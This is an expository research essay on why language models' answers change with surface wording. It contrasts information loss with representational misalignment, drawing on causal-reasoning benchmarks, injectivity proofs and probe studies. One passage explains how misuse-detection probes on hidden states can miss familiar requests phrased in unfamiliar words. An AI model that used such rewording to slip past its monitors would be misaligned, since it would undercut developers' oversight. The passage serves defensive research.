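# Information Loss or Representational Misalignment: Diagnosing Why a Language Model's Answer Changes with Surface Wording

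## Two explanations for a change of answer

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to change its answer when only the wording of a question changes. Researchers have documented it for years, mostly by counting how many answers change, but these counts don't distinguish between two possible causes. After the rewording, the model may lack information it needs to answer, or it may still have that information and fail to use it.

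CLadder, a benchmark of causal-reasoning problems that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, includes a question about a husband who sets an alarm with probability 77%. The alarm rings with probability 76% if he sets it and 26% if he doesn't. The task is to say, yes or no, whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent overall. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) prints this question beside a version that replaces "husband" with X2 and "alarm" with X3 throughout, so the task becomes to say whether X3 is less likely to ring than to stay silent, given how often X2 sets it.

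The version with names is the original prompt, and the version with placeholders is the reworded prompt. Both have the same percentages, verbs, sentence order and final question. In both, the probability that the alarm, or X3, rings is 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645. Ringing is the more likely outcome, so the correct answer to both prompts is "no", even if the reworded one reads badly. Yu finds that several models answer the original prompt correctly more often than the reworded one, by margins that differ widely between benchmarks.

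Newer models still show the effect. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested models on scenes from a Chinese palace drama whose characters insult one another politely. They then renamed the characters but kept the dialogue and the relations between roles. On 508 items, the accuracy of Alibaba's large model Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.91% to 58.17%. That is a big drop for a change of names, but the old names may have been a real clue. The drama is based on a novel and is the subject of a podcast and many hours of commentary, so the model could have learned in training who schemes against whom.

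*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on many kinds of surface change. On average across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change (such as typos or odd spacing) lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its drops are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use.

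### From prompt to answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which one Llama model splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by using the vectors at other positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Because of this mixing, a hidden state near the end of the alarm question can hold much more than the last word, such as the percentages or the direction of the comparison.

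The decision token is the last token of the prompt. The model projects this token's final hidden state onto its vocabulary, which gives every possible first token of the answer a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Yu compares only the permitted answers, here "yes" and "no", and takes the more probable one as the model's answer. The model therefore can't write out the sum first, and any processing of the three percentages has to happen within its layers.

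The read-out consists of the remaining layers and the final projection, which turn a hidden state into an answer. Researchers use two main tools to study the hidden states that precede it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states, such as which names the original question used. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, skips the remaining layers and applies the final projection to an earlier hidden state to get an intermediate answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, writes the lens as z_l = W_out h^l, where h^l is the hidden state after layer l, W_out is the model's output matrix and z_l is the resulting list of scores. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training on labelled examples.

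### Lost or misread

The information-loss explanation is that the reworded prompt lacks information needed to answer, or that this information can no longer be extracted from the model's hidden states.

A prompt can lose information without its writer noticing. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a school problem about four books on a shelf, whose thicknesses add up to 188 mm. One rewording turns the statements into questions, beginning with how much thinner the third book is than the second. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, replied that it had too little information. The paper prints an abridged form of this rewording that contains none of the measurements, and for that form Phi-4 is right. Thakur and colleagues count the reply as a failure because another language model had approved the full rewording as still leading to 188 mm. They did not compare that model's approvals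 with human judgement. If this approval was a mistake, the information was lost before Phi-4 received the question.

The alarm pair does not have this defect, because both prompts contain all three percentages. Information could still be lost inside the model if the layers failed to carry the percentages, or which variable affects which, to the decision token.

Variable names are a harder case. "Husband" and "alarm" bring in general knowledge, such as that people set alarms to make them ring. The calculation doesn't need this knowledge, but a model may use it. *Caliper* (2026), in which Yu and Shuigeng Zhou introduced the placeholder rewording, supports this possibility, because the difference in accuracy collapsed on questions whose variable names were already invented words. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models' reported accuracy reflects memorised word associations more than causal inference.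 If they are right, the reworded prompt keeps everything a sound method needs but removes the associations the model was using. Whether that counts as information loss depends on whether "needed" means needed by a sound method or by the model's own method.

In the representational misalignment explanation, the information is still present after the rewording, but in a form that the model reads out differently. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula that takes its figures from column C will go wrong if someone deletes that column or inserts a new one before it, but after the insertion all the figures are still in the sheet. "Misalignment" here means a mismatch between an internal representation and the computation that uses it, rather than the more familiar mismatch between an AI system's goals and what people intend.

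Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, find that large language models disperse prompts of the same meaning internally, whereas smaller neural networks cluster them. A read-out that works for one wording may then receive a rather different vector for another. This is compatible with both explanations, since a hidden state can lie far from its counterpart and still contain the answer, or lie far from it because the answer is gone.

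The two explanations call for different remedies. If information is lost, the remedy is a better prompt or a model that preserves more of what it reads. Better prompts sometimes work. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from prompts that never properly state the task or the permitted labels. On multiple-choice questions, clear instructions cut the spread in accuracy across ten prompts from 20–30% to 2–3%. They also hold that the models could do the task internally and failed only at the output, which sounds more like misreading than information loss. But when they probed the hidden states, the labels were harder to decode under the vague prompts, which complicates that claim.

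It is hard to imagine a better prompt for the alarm question, other than one that restores the names. Yu and Zhou tried direct prompting, step-by-step reasoning and a more structured prompt, and the difference remained under all three. This is evidence against fixing the problem through instructions, but it does not rule out information loss inside the model.

If the model retains the information but misreads it, the read-out needs repair, and a small change to the weights might be enough. This repair would not have to teach the model anything about alarms or probabilities. If the information is lost, training could raise the score on reworded prompts only by supplying a substitute, such as a memorised pattern of answers.

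### Failed test items and missed warnings

Benchmarks usually put each question in a single wording, and readers take a wrong answer to mean that the model lacks the ability being tested. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested this by asking more than twenty models the same questions, typically in seven to ten equivalent wordings. They call a question "reliable" for a model that gets every wording right, "absent" for one that gets every wording wrong, and "brittle" otherwise. For the median model, 37% of questions were brittle on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 55% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result to most of the other wordings for a median of 11.3% of MMLU questions and 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions.

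Random variation in the output only partly explains why answers change. On TruthfulQA, two samples from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

One wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. One right answer among several wordings is also weak evidence that it has the knowledge, at least on multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing independently among four options would be right at least once in eight wordings about 90% of the time. Even when wording really does affect the answer, the cause can be either lost information or a failure to use information correctly. If the wording caused the model to lose information, the wrong answer fairly reflects what the model can do with that wording. If the model had the information but failed to use it correctly, the score understates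 what the model has learned, and a small change to its weights might correct the answer.

The same uncertainty affects monitors, such as the probes some developers train on hidden states to flag dangerous requests or unreliable answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes effectively complement text-only classifiers in detecting misuse for cyberattacks, but that inputs unlike the training data remain difficult for both. A familiar request in unfamiliar words is one such input. If a monitor misses it but the warning signal is still in the hidden state, developers can recover the signal by training the probe on more varied wordings. Otherwise, more training on the same states won't help, and they have to look at other layers or positions, or at something other than hidden states.

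There is evidence for both situations. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to estimate how far a model's answers can be trusted. The probes did well on data like their training data and much worse on other datasets and tasks, but simple probes newly trained on each kind of data performed well. Stacey and colleagues infer that the information is still present and that its relation to the hidden states changes. Moving from question answering to summarisation is a much larger shift than replacing a noun with X3.

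Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, favour the other explanation. They altered true and false statements with typos, inverted word order and translation, and trained new probes on the altered versions. These probes also became worse at separating true from false statements as the text became less like ordinary training data. Haller and colleagues distinguish brittle performance from brittle knowledge, and take their result as a sign of brittle knowledge. Both findings can be right, since they concern different properties and different changes to the input.

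A monitor also has its own read-out, which can fail on a reworded prompt that the model handles correctly. The monitor's failure therefore does not by itself show that the model has lost or misread information.

Yu's *Vernier* study, which uses matched prompts like the alarm pair, is the most direct attempt to decide between the two explanations. Yu measures the answers and hidden states for both wordings, slightly updates the model's weights by training on both, and then measures again. Yu concludes that representational misalignment better explains the results in some models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters. Others, such as Phi-3-mini, did not show the changes that this explanation predicts.

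## What it means for a model to lose information

Information can go missing at three points between a question and its answer. The prompt text may omit it. The layers may fail to carry it into the hidden state at the decision token. Or the hidden state may contain it in a form that a particular decoder can't extract. A decoder here is anything that turns a hidden state into a guess at the answer, such as the model's read-out or a probe.

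A toy model shows how a decoding failure can look like a missing answer. Each question has an answer y, which is +1 or -1 equally often, and the hidden state is a pair of numbers. Under the original wording, the state is (2y, 0), and the read-out is always right because it takes the sign of the first coordinate. Suppose that rewording the questions cuts its accuracy to 50%, which is chance. The state may now be noise unrelated to y. It may also be (0, 2y), which still contains the answer, but in the second coordinate, which the read-out does not use.

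### What no layer can restore

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats a language model as a chain, X → T → Ŷ. The prompt X determines the internal state T, and the model produces its output Ŷ from T alone. Let Y be the correct answer. The mutual information between prompt and answer is I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the prompt. For yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, H(Y) is one bit. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

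I(Ŷ; Y) ≤ I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Two questions with the same text produce the same hidden state and the same answer probabilities, so if their correct answers differ, the model can't reliably answer both correctly. Extra layers don't help, and neither does step-by-step reasoning, since the model generates the steps from the same prompt. Looking up a fact can help because it adds text to the prompt.

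Deleting a percentage from the alarm question counts as a loss if the remaining text no longer determines the answer. Deleting the 26% would not be a loss, because the other two percentages already put the probability of ringing above one half (0.77 × 0.76 = 0.585). Deleting the 76% would be, because the alarm would probably ring if the missing figure were above about 57% and probably not if it were below, so the text would fit either answer.

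A model could still guess from the word "alarm" that the missing figure is probably high. Mutual information accounts for such guesses, because H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left to an ideal observer who knows the joint distribution of questions and answers. The names therefore carry some information about the answer when the question is incomplete, and replacing "alarm" with X3 loses part of it. When the question is complete, the three percentages determine the answer, so H(Y | X) is zero for both wordings and the names add no further information.

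The inequality also applies to properties other than the answer. Once the word "alarm" is removed from the prompt, the model's layers can recover it only to the extent that the remaining words imply it. Here, "ringing" and "silent" make it fairly easy to infer.

### Why different prompts keep different states

The layers can't add information missing from the prompt, but they could discard some of what is there. Many researchers assumed that they do, because several components of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, can give different inputs the same output. Normalisation, for example, discards a vector's scale.

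Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the model as a whole almost never merges two prompts. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chatbots, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. Suppose training starts from random weights with a continuous distribution and takes any finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

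r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for all pairs of different prompts s and s′.

The theorem therefore applies to the state at the decision token.

The proof relies on the components of most modern transformers being real-analytic in the weights, which makes their combinations real-analytic too. A function is real-analytic if a power series describes it around every point, as with polynomials and exponentials. For two given prompts, let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) - r(s′; θ)‖² be the squared distance between their states, which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So if even one choice of weights separates the two prompts, they collide only for a set of weights with measure zero. For prompts that differ before the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues construct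 such a choice by making one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, attend almost entirely to the first token that differs.

Random initial weights have no chance of landing on a given set without volume. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the set of weights where any pair of prompts collides also has no volume. During training, a gradient-descent step moves the weights from θ to θ - η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. This map is locally invertible except on another set of measure zero, so it can't squash a region that has volume onto the set where prompts collide.

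Probes often read earlier layers, which need a separate argument. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that at each layer, either some pair of prompts gets the same representation whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give every pair different representations.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web text and code, compared the last-token states of about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In a harsher test on two small models, they extended each of the ten prompts with the closest states with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

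Prompts with the same correct answer also have different final states. The team wrote translation and arithmetic prompts that differed only in a separator, such as an arrow or a colon, and the distance between their final states in Llama-3.1-8B was never less than 4.2. An original prompt and its reworded version will therefore have different states in practically any model, whether or not the model answers both correctly.

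Because the hidden states are unique, someone who has them can recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues do this one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the hidden state at that position. In a test on GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts, taking 28 seconds each on average. The algorithm needs the states at every position, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last state for future work.

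Even when the hidden states at every position are available, how much text a search recovers depends on its method. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) searched for GPT-2's input by adjusting a continuous vector and converting it to a token only at the end. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with the standard settings and 97.5% with more search steps and more candidate tokens. The hidden states contained the text in both cases. Most of the errors were common function words, which have many close neighbours among the model's token vectors.

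### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem has narrow exceptions. Anyone can build a model with collisions by giving two tokens identical vectors. The proof also requires real-analytic activation functions, which excludes the older ReLU function because it has a kink at zero. This hardly matters for current practice, since all 18 model families and versions that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth alternatives.

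Finite precision is a more serious gap, because computers don't store exact real numbers. As von Strauss points out, the proof does not cover low-precision training or the common practice of clipping large updates. Quantization, which stores numbers at very low precision to save memory, can cause collisions. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits, or about sixteen levels per number, the states of 1,713 pairs of prompts became identical, mostly in the deeper layers. No pairs became identical at 8 bits. This is consistent with the fact that two states can't merge if rounding moves each by less than half the smallest distance between any two states. Rounding the weights instead of the states seems less harmful, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in three models with 4-bit weights.

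At ordinary precision, a model's hidden state determines the prompt, so I(T; Y) = I(X; Y). An observer with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the question from the state and answer it from scratch. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

That is true in the strict sense, but that sense is too broad to be very useful. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's output probabilities. A model that wrongly answers "yes" to the alarm question therefore still "has" the whole question, percentages included, in the far decimal places of its next-token probabilities. Injectivity also doesn't guarantee that a difference between two states has any noticeable effect. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses Fisher information to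 identify the directions in which a small change to the state most alters the predicted token. Two states may differ mainly in other directions, where changes affect the prediction less.

Information loss is worth testing as an explanation only if it means either that the prompt text lost information or that a realistic decoder can no longer extract some information from the model's state. If it meant strict erasure inside the model, we would know without an experiment that the explanation was false for nearly every model and every rewording.

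### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the second meaning precise, using the example of intercepted enemy messages in code. The messages are nearly worthless to anyone without the key, but in Shannon's classical theory they are as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt them.

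Their definition therefore starts from a set V of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes. Each decoder f looks at a state t and assigns a probability f[t](y) to each answer y. The uncertainty that remains for the best permitted decoder is

H_V(Y | T) = inf over f in V of E[-log f[t](y)],

where E is the average over questions and "inf" is the lowest value that the decoders in V can reach or approach. The usable information in the state is the reduction in uncertainty compared with not seeing the state at all:

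I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) - H_V(Y | T).

If V contains every possible decoder, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller sets, it can be much lower. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that a decoder always be able to ignore the state.

In the toy model, guessing 50–50 gives a log loss of -log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per question. Under the original wording, a linear probe can assign the right answer a probability close to 1, which brings the loss close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

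Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Decrypting a message increases it for an ordinary reader, and a layer can likewise make an answer easier to extract without adding anything to what the prompt contained. Usable information can also decrease without any information being erased. Suppose a layer replaces (2y, 0) with (2ys, 2s), where s is +1 for some questions and -1 for others, regardless of the answer. A linear probe can no longer extract the answer from the state, as the cases below show, so the usable information falls from 1 bit to 0. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates, it gets 4y, which restores the usable information to 1 bit.

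Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from each layer of RoBERTa, an older language model. Usable information declined in the later layers, but only the information that the word alone reveals. Information that depends on context remained usable much deeper into the network.

de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, found something similar when they compressed hidden states to send them between devices. A layer that computes a fixed function can't add entropy, so an ideal compressor would never need more bits for a deeper layer. Their learned compressors did need more, which they attribute mainly to the growing complexity of the states. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take the idea further and argue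 that information depends on the observer in general. A pseudorandom generator, for example, turns a short key into a long sequence that looks random to any observer with realistic computing power and no key.

Hewitt and colleagues regard the choice of V, the set of decoders, as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. A very small set may miss an answer that the model itself can use, since the model's remaining layers are not linear. A very large set could include a decoder strong enough to extract the three percentages from the alarm question and do the arithmetic itself. Its success would show that the percentages were preserved, but not that the model had come any closer to an answer.

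### Five states a rewording could produce

The table gives the accuracy of four decoders on five possible states of the toy model after rewording. Researchers train the transferred linear probe on the original wording and leave it unchanged. They train the new probes on reworded questions and test them on other reworded questions.

| State after rewording | Model's read-out | Transferred linear probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
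|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased: noise only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rotated: (0, 2y) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted: (2y - 3, 0) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Item-dependent: (2ys, 2s) | 50% | 50% | 50% (at best 75%) | 100% |
| Unchanged: (2y, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the rotated case the first coordinate is always zero, so the read-out receives no information. The transferred probe receives none either, because the second coordinate never varied in its training data and ordinary training gave that coordinate no weight. A new linear probe learns to use the second coordinate.

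In the shifted case, the first coordinate is -1 when the correct answer is +1, and -5 when the correct answer is -1. Both coordinates are negative, so the read-out and the transferred probe output -1 every time and are right half the time. A new linear probe moves the dividing line from 0 to -3 and makes no mistakes.

The item-dependent state has four equally common values. The answer +1 produces (2, 2) and (-2, -2), and the answer -1 produces (-2, 2) and (2, -2). These are the corners of a square, with matching answers at opposite corners. The read-out is right only when s is +1. Any linear score has the same average over the +1 corners as over the -1 corners, so a linear probe that outputs probabilities does best by assigning 50% to each answer. Its usable information is therefore zero. A straight line chosen only for accuracy could separate one corner from the other three and classify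 three of the four correctly, which gives the 75% accuracy. A nonlinear probe can recover every answer by multiplying the coordinates.

The read-out and the transferred probe both score 50% in the erased, rotated, shifted and item-dependent cases, so a researcher can't tell from their failure whether the answer is gone. The researcher can find out with the new probes, but only for the kinds of encoding those probes can learn.

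Two of the toy states cannot occur exactly in a real model. Injectivity rules out a perfectly unchanged state, because two different prompts would then produce the same state. It also rules out true erasure, because what looks like noise would have to be some scrambled function of the prompt, as with the coded messages, and a decoder with the key could unscramble it. The toy leaves out the thousands of other coordinates in which a real state records which question it came from.

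### Lost to which decoder?

In the rotated and shifted cases, usable information is zero when the only decoder allowed is the model's own read-out, with the option of ignoring the state, but it stays at 1 bit for a new linear probe. Representational misalignment is therefore a kind of information loss, but only relative to the read-out. The two explanations differ on whether a better decoder could still find the answer, so choosing between them depends on which decoders one allows. In the item-dependent case, the information counts as lost if only linear probes are allowed, but as misread if nonlinear probes are allowed too.

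Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, apply this comparison to real models, though not to rewording. They study traces that training texts leave in a model, and measure how well two decoders, a new linear probe and the model's own final projection, predict the next token from each layer's hidden states. They score each decoder by its improvement over a baseline based only on token frequency, and call the probe's improvement decodable information and the final projection's improvement used information. When they trained models with two methods based on reinforcement learning, used information fell by as much as 0.83 nats (about 1.2 bits). Across all their training methods, decodable information changed by no more than 0.10 nats. Most of what the final projection could no longer extract was still available to a linear probe, as in the rotated and shifted cases.

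Used information can be negative, as it was in the early layers of the models not trained on the task. This can happen because the final projection is a fixed decoder that always uses the state, and a confident wrong answer has a higher log loss than a 50/50 guess. If the toy read-out put 90% on its chosen answer, its average loss on the shifted state would be about 1.74 bits per question, compared with 1 bit for guessing. However, a low score in an early layer does not necessarily mean that the model misreads the state. The final projection normally receives its input from the last layer, and the layers in between may still convert the state into a form it can use.

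Yu defines an information deficit as the absence of "story-level content needed to answer" from the reworded prompt. Where the tests come out as predicted, Yu concludes that replacing the names did not simply erase the content relevant to the answer. Injectivity almost guarantees this, without a test, for anything that the reworded text still determines. Yu's experiments add to this only if they show which decoders can still recover the content, and whether the model's own read-out could recover it after a small correction. Two of the toy cases can each be repaired by one correction that works for every question: adding 3 to the first coordinate for the shifted state, and swapping the coordinates for the rotated one. No fixed shift or rotation repairs the item-dependent state, even though it still contains every answer.

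## Writing two prompts that carry the same information

If a rewording deletes something the answer depends on, no layer can restore it, and searching the model's hidden states won't reveal the cause. A diagnosis therefore has to start by comparing the two prompts. Yu took the placeholder rewording and the three benchmarks from *Caliper*, so any flaw in the rewording affects both studies.

### Replacing the names

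A program generates CLadder's questions from structural causal models. Each model specifies the variables, the causal graph (which variables affect which) and the probabilities. Each question comes with its causal model, the English name of each variable, the question type and the correct answer.

To reword a question, Yu and Zhou take the variable names in this record that occur in the text and assign them placeholders, numbered X1, X2 and so on in order of first appearance. They add variants of each name, mainly plurals, including irregular ones such as "wives" and "feet", so that "husband" and "husbands" get the same placeholder. The program replaces every whole-word match, ignoring case. It starts with the longest names so that "tar deposit" is replaced as a whole before a shorter name can match part of it. Numbers, probability terms, causal connectives and function words stay the same.

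Yu and Zhou list four things that this edit preserves: the causal graph, the joint probabilities of the variables, the query with its type, and the correct answer. It follows that for any ideal reasoner R that works directly from the causal model and the query,

R(P0) = R(P1).

They conclude, without enough support, that if a language model answers the two prompts differently, the cause must be its sensitivity to the wording. The four properties hold for the record, which the edit does not change, but they don't establish that the reworded prompt still conveys what is in the record. This matters because a language model reads only the prompt, which R never reads.

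### The wording gap and its statistics

The wording gap is a model's accuracy on the original prompts minus its accuracy on the reworded ones, in percentage points. Suppose the model gets b questions right only in the original wording and c questions right only in the reworded one, out of n. Questions that it gets right both times or wrong both times cancel out, so

gap = 100 × (b − c) / n.

Yu found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.5% on 200 CLadder questions with the original prompts and 54.5% with the reworded ones, a drop of 8.0 points, or 16 questions. Yu's other statistics are consistent with the model answering 22 questions correctly only in the original wording (b) and 6 only in the reworded version (c).

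Yu computes two of these statistics from the pairs. A paired bootstrap draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keeps both results for each question together. Over many such draws, the middle 95% of the accuracy gaps runs from 3.0 to 13.0 points. McNemar's test uses only the 28 questions where the wording mattered. If neither wording were better, each of these would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur about 0.4% of the time. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, instead of pairing them, would give a wider interval of roughly −2 to 18 points, which includes zero.

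The 8-point gap did not replicate on a larger sample. On 1,000 CLadder questions, Yu measured gaps of 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.5 for the 14B version, 1.0 for the 32B version and 2.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, and all four intervals include zero. A second 1,000-question evaluation in *Vernier* gives somewhat larger gaps for two of these models, 2.4 and 2.8 points, and the interval for the 2.8-point gap (0.5 to 5.2) excludes zero. There is little gap to explain on CLadder as a whole. Yu therefore treats the CLadder results as a sanity check and bases the behavioural case on the other two benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE.

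### Where the gaps are large

CRASS consists of multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE tests commonsense knowledge of causes and effects. The table shows average accuracy on the original and reworded prompts in *Caliper*, with the gap in brackets. The CLadder row covers only interventional questions, which ask what an action would change.

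| Benchmark | Local models (3.8B to 14B) | Nine larger models (70B and above) |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventional | 61.8% → 54.2% (7.6) | 64.2% → 57.5% (6.7) |
| CRASS | 74.8% → 47.8% (27.0) | 91.6% → 62.0% (29.6) |
| e-CARE | 68.3% → 57.2% (11.1) | 81.1% → 63.0% (18.1) |

The CLadder average for the local models covers five models. The other two local averages leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which chose the same option every time. Larger size does not reduce the loss much, and on e-CARE the larger models lose more, partly because they start from higher scores. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, had smaller gaps of 3.2, 15.7 and 15.1 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

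Most of the difference between the 7.6 points on CLadder and Yu's 1.0 to 2.2 comes from the choice of questions. For the local models, the gap was −0.4 points on observational questions, such as whether the alarm is more likely to ring than not, and 2.7 on counterfactual ones. With 500 questions of each kind, the overall average is about 3.3. The interval of 6.4 to 8.8 around the 7.6 is also too narrow. It matches what one gets by resampling the five models, which accounts for differences between models but not for chance in which questions were sampled.

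Among the interventional questions, accuracy fell most on those about the average treatment effect, which is the difference an action makes to the chance of an outcome. It dropped 10.7 points, from 72.0% to 61.3%. Yu and Zhou see this as a sign of memorisation, because these questions most resemble claims that would have appeared in a model's training data, such as that smoking causes cancer. Qwen2.5-14B is an exception, losing only 3.1 points on these questions but 13.9 on questions about controlling for a common cause.

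The gap also varies by topic. It was 21.3 points for vaccines, 16.7 for obesity and 12.1 for smoking, but it reversed for water, at −8.8. Yu and Zhou label the five topics with the largest gaps "high-prior" and the five with the smallest "neutral". The first label suits vaccines and obesity, but it is less clear what strong beliefs a model would have about candles and penguins, which tie for the second-largest gap at 18.5 points each.

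The main check uses the CLadder questions with invented names, where there are no familiar words to lose. The average gap on these questions was −0.04 points.

There is a simpler reason to expect small gaps in some of these groups. Suppose a rewording flips a share f of yes-or-no answers at random, whether they were right or wrong. A model with accuracy a then falls to a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f, so the gap is

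f × (2a − 1).

At an accuracy of 50% this is zero for any f, because as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. At 72%, with 14% of answers flipping (the 28 out of 200 above), it is about 6 points. The local models had almost no accuracy above chance to lose: they scored 50.8% on the original observational questions and were near chance on the questions with invented names, where Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" every time. A general disturbance would therefore produce the same null result on observational questions that Yu and Zhou take as ruling out a general increase in difficulty. It would also produce more than half of the gap on average treatment effects.

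A better argument for their view is that the models were already near chance on invented names. They answered 61.8% of interventional questions about familiar things correctly, but lost much of that ability when the things were unfamiliar.

### Does the content survive?

In one of the three question pairs that Yu and Zhou print, an alarm rings with probability 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do. The original question is whether drinking coffee will increase the chance of the alarm ringing, and the answer is yes.

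The variable is named "drinking", and the verb "drink" in the premises is not among the variants on the replacement list, so the reworded premises still compare people who drink coffee with people who don't. But the final question is now whether "X2 coffee" will increase the chance of ringing X1, and nothing in the text connects X2 with drinking. A sensible reader would guess the connection, but X2 could also stand for "avoiding", and then the answer would be no. Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer from yes to no, with a probability close to one half. Yu and Zhou count this as a failure of the model, although the edit deleted the link that the question depends on.

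Another pair is just as ungrammatical but keeps the links between its premises and its question. The original gives the probabilities of low cholesterol and of having a sister, for patients with and without a drug. The question is whether having a sister will increase the chance of low cholesterol. The program replaced "having" with X3 in both the premises and the question, so "X3 a sister" refers to the same thing in both.

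This pair has a different problem, which affects both wordings. Low cholesterol has a probability of 71% without the drug and 76% with it, and having a sister 48% without and 8% with. The official answer, "no", follows if the drug affects cholesterol only by changing whether patients have a sister, because the effect of having a sister is then

(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125.

This odd assumption is part of the causal graph in the record, but the printed question does not state it. A model that answers "no" to the original may simply be using background knowledge that sisters don't affect cholesterol. When a prompt leaves out the graph, replacing familiar names with placeholders makes the graph harder to guess.

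Even so, most reworded CLadder questions probably remain answerable. When Yu and Zhou gave Qwen2.5-14B five solved examples before each question, it answered 72.2% of the reworded interventional questions correctly, compared with 64.0% of the originals without examples. Several models also exceeded 90% on reworded CLadder questions after Yu trained them on both wordings, although a model can learn from training how a program generates the questions as well as how to solve them.

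CRASS and e-CARE have no causal models or lists of variables, so Yu and Zhou use a part-of-speech tagger to find every noun in the premise, the question and the options, and then replace them all. They argue that this preserves the structural relation between premise and options because the verbs, adverbs and prepositions stay the same. But the answers depend on everyday knowledge about the things the nouns name.

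In an invented example in this style, a waiter drops a plate on a cushion, and the question is what would have happened if he had dropped it on a rock. The options are that the plate would have broken or stayed whole. In the reworded version, an X1 drops an X2 on an X3, and the question is what would have happened on an X4. Swapping the cushion and the rock in the original changes the correct answer but leaves the reworded prompt exactly the same, so no model can answer the reworded prompt correctly in both cases.

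Rewording damages some questions less than this. On reworded prompts the larger models averaged 62.0% on CRASS and 63.0% on e-CARE, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, which always chose the same option, scored 32.9% and 50.0%. The remaining verbs and adjectives evidently carry some information about the answer.

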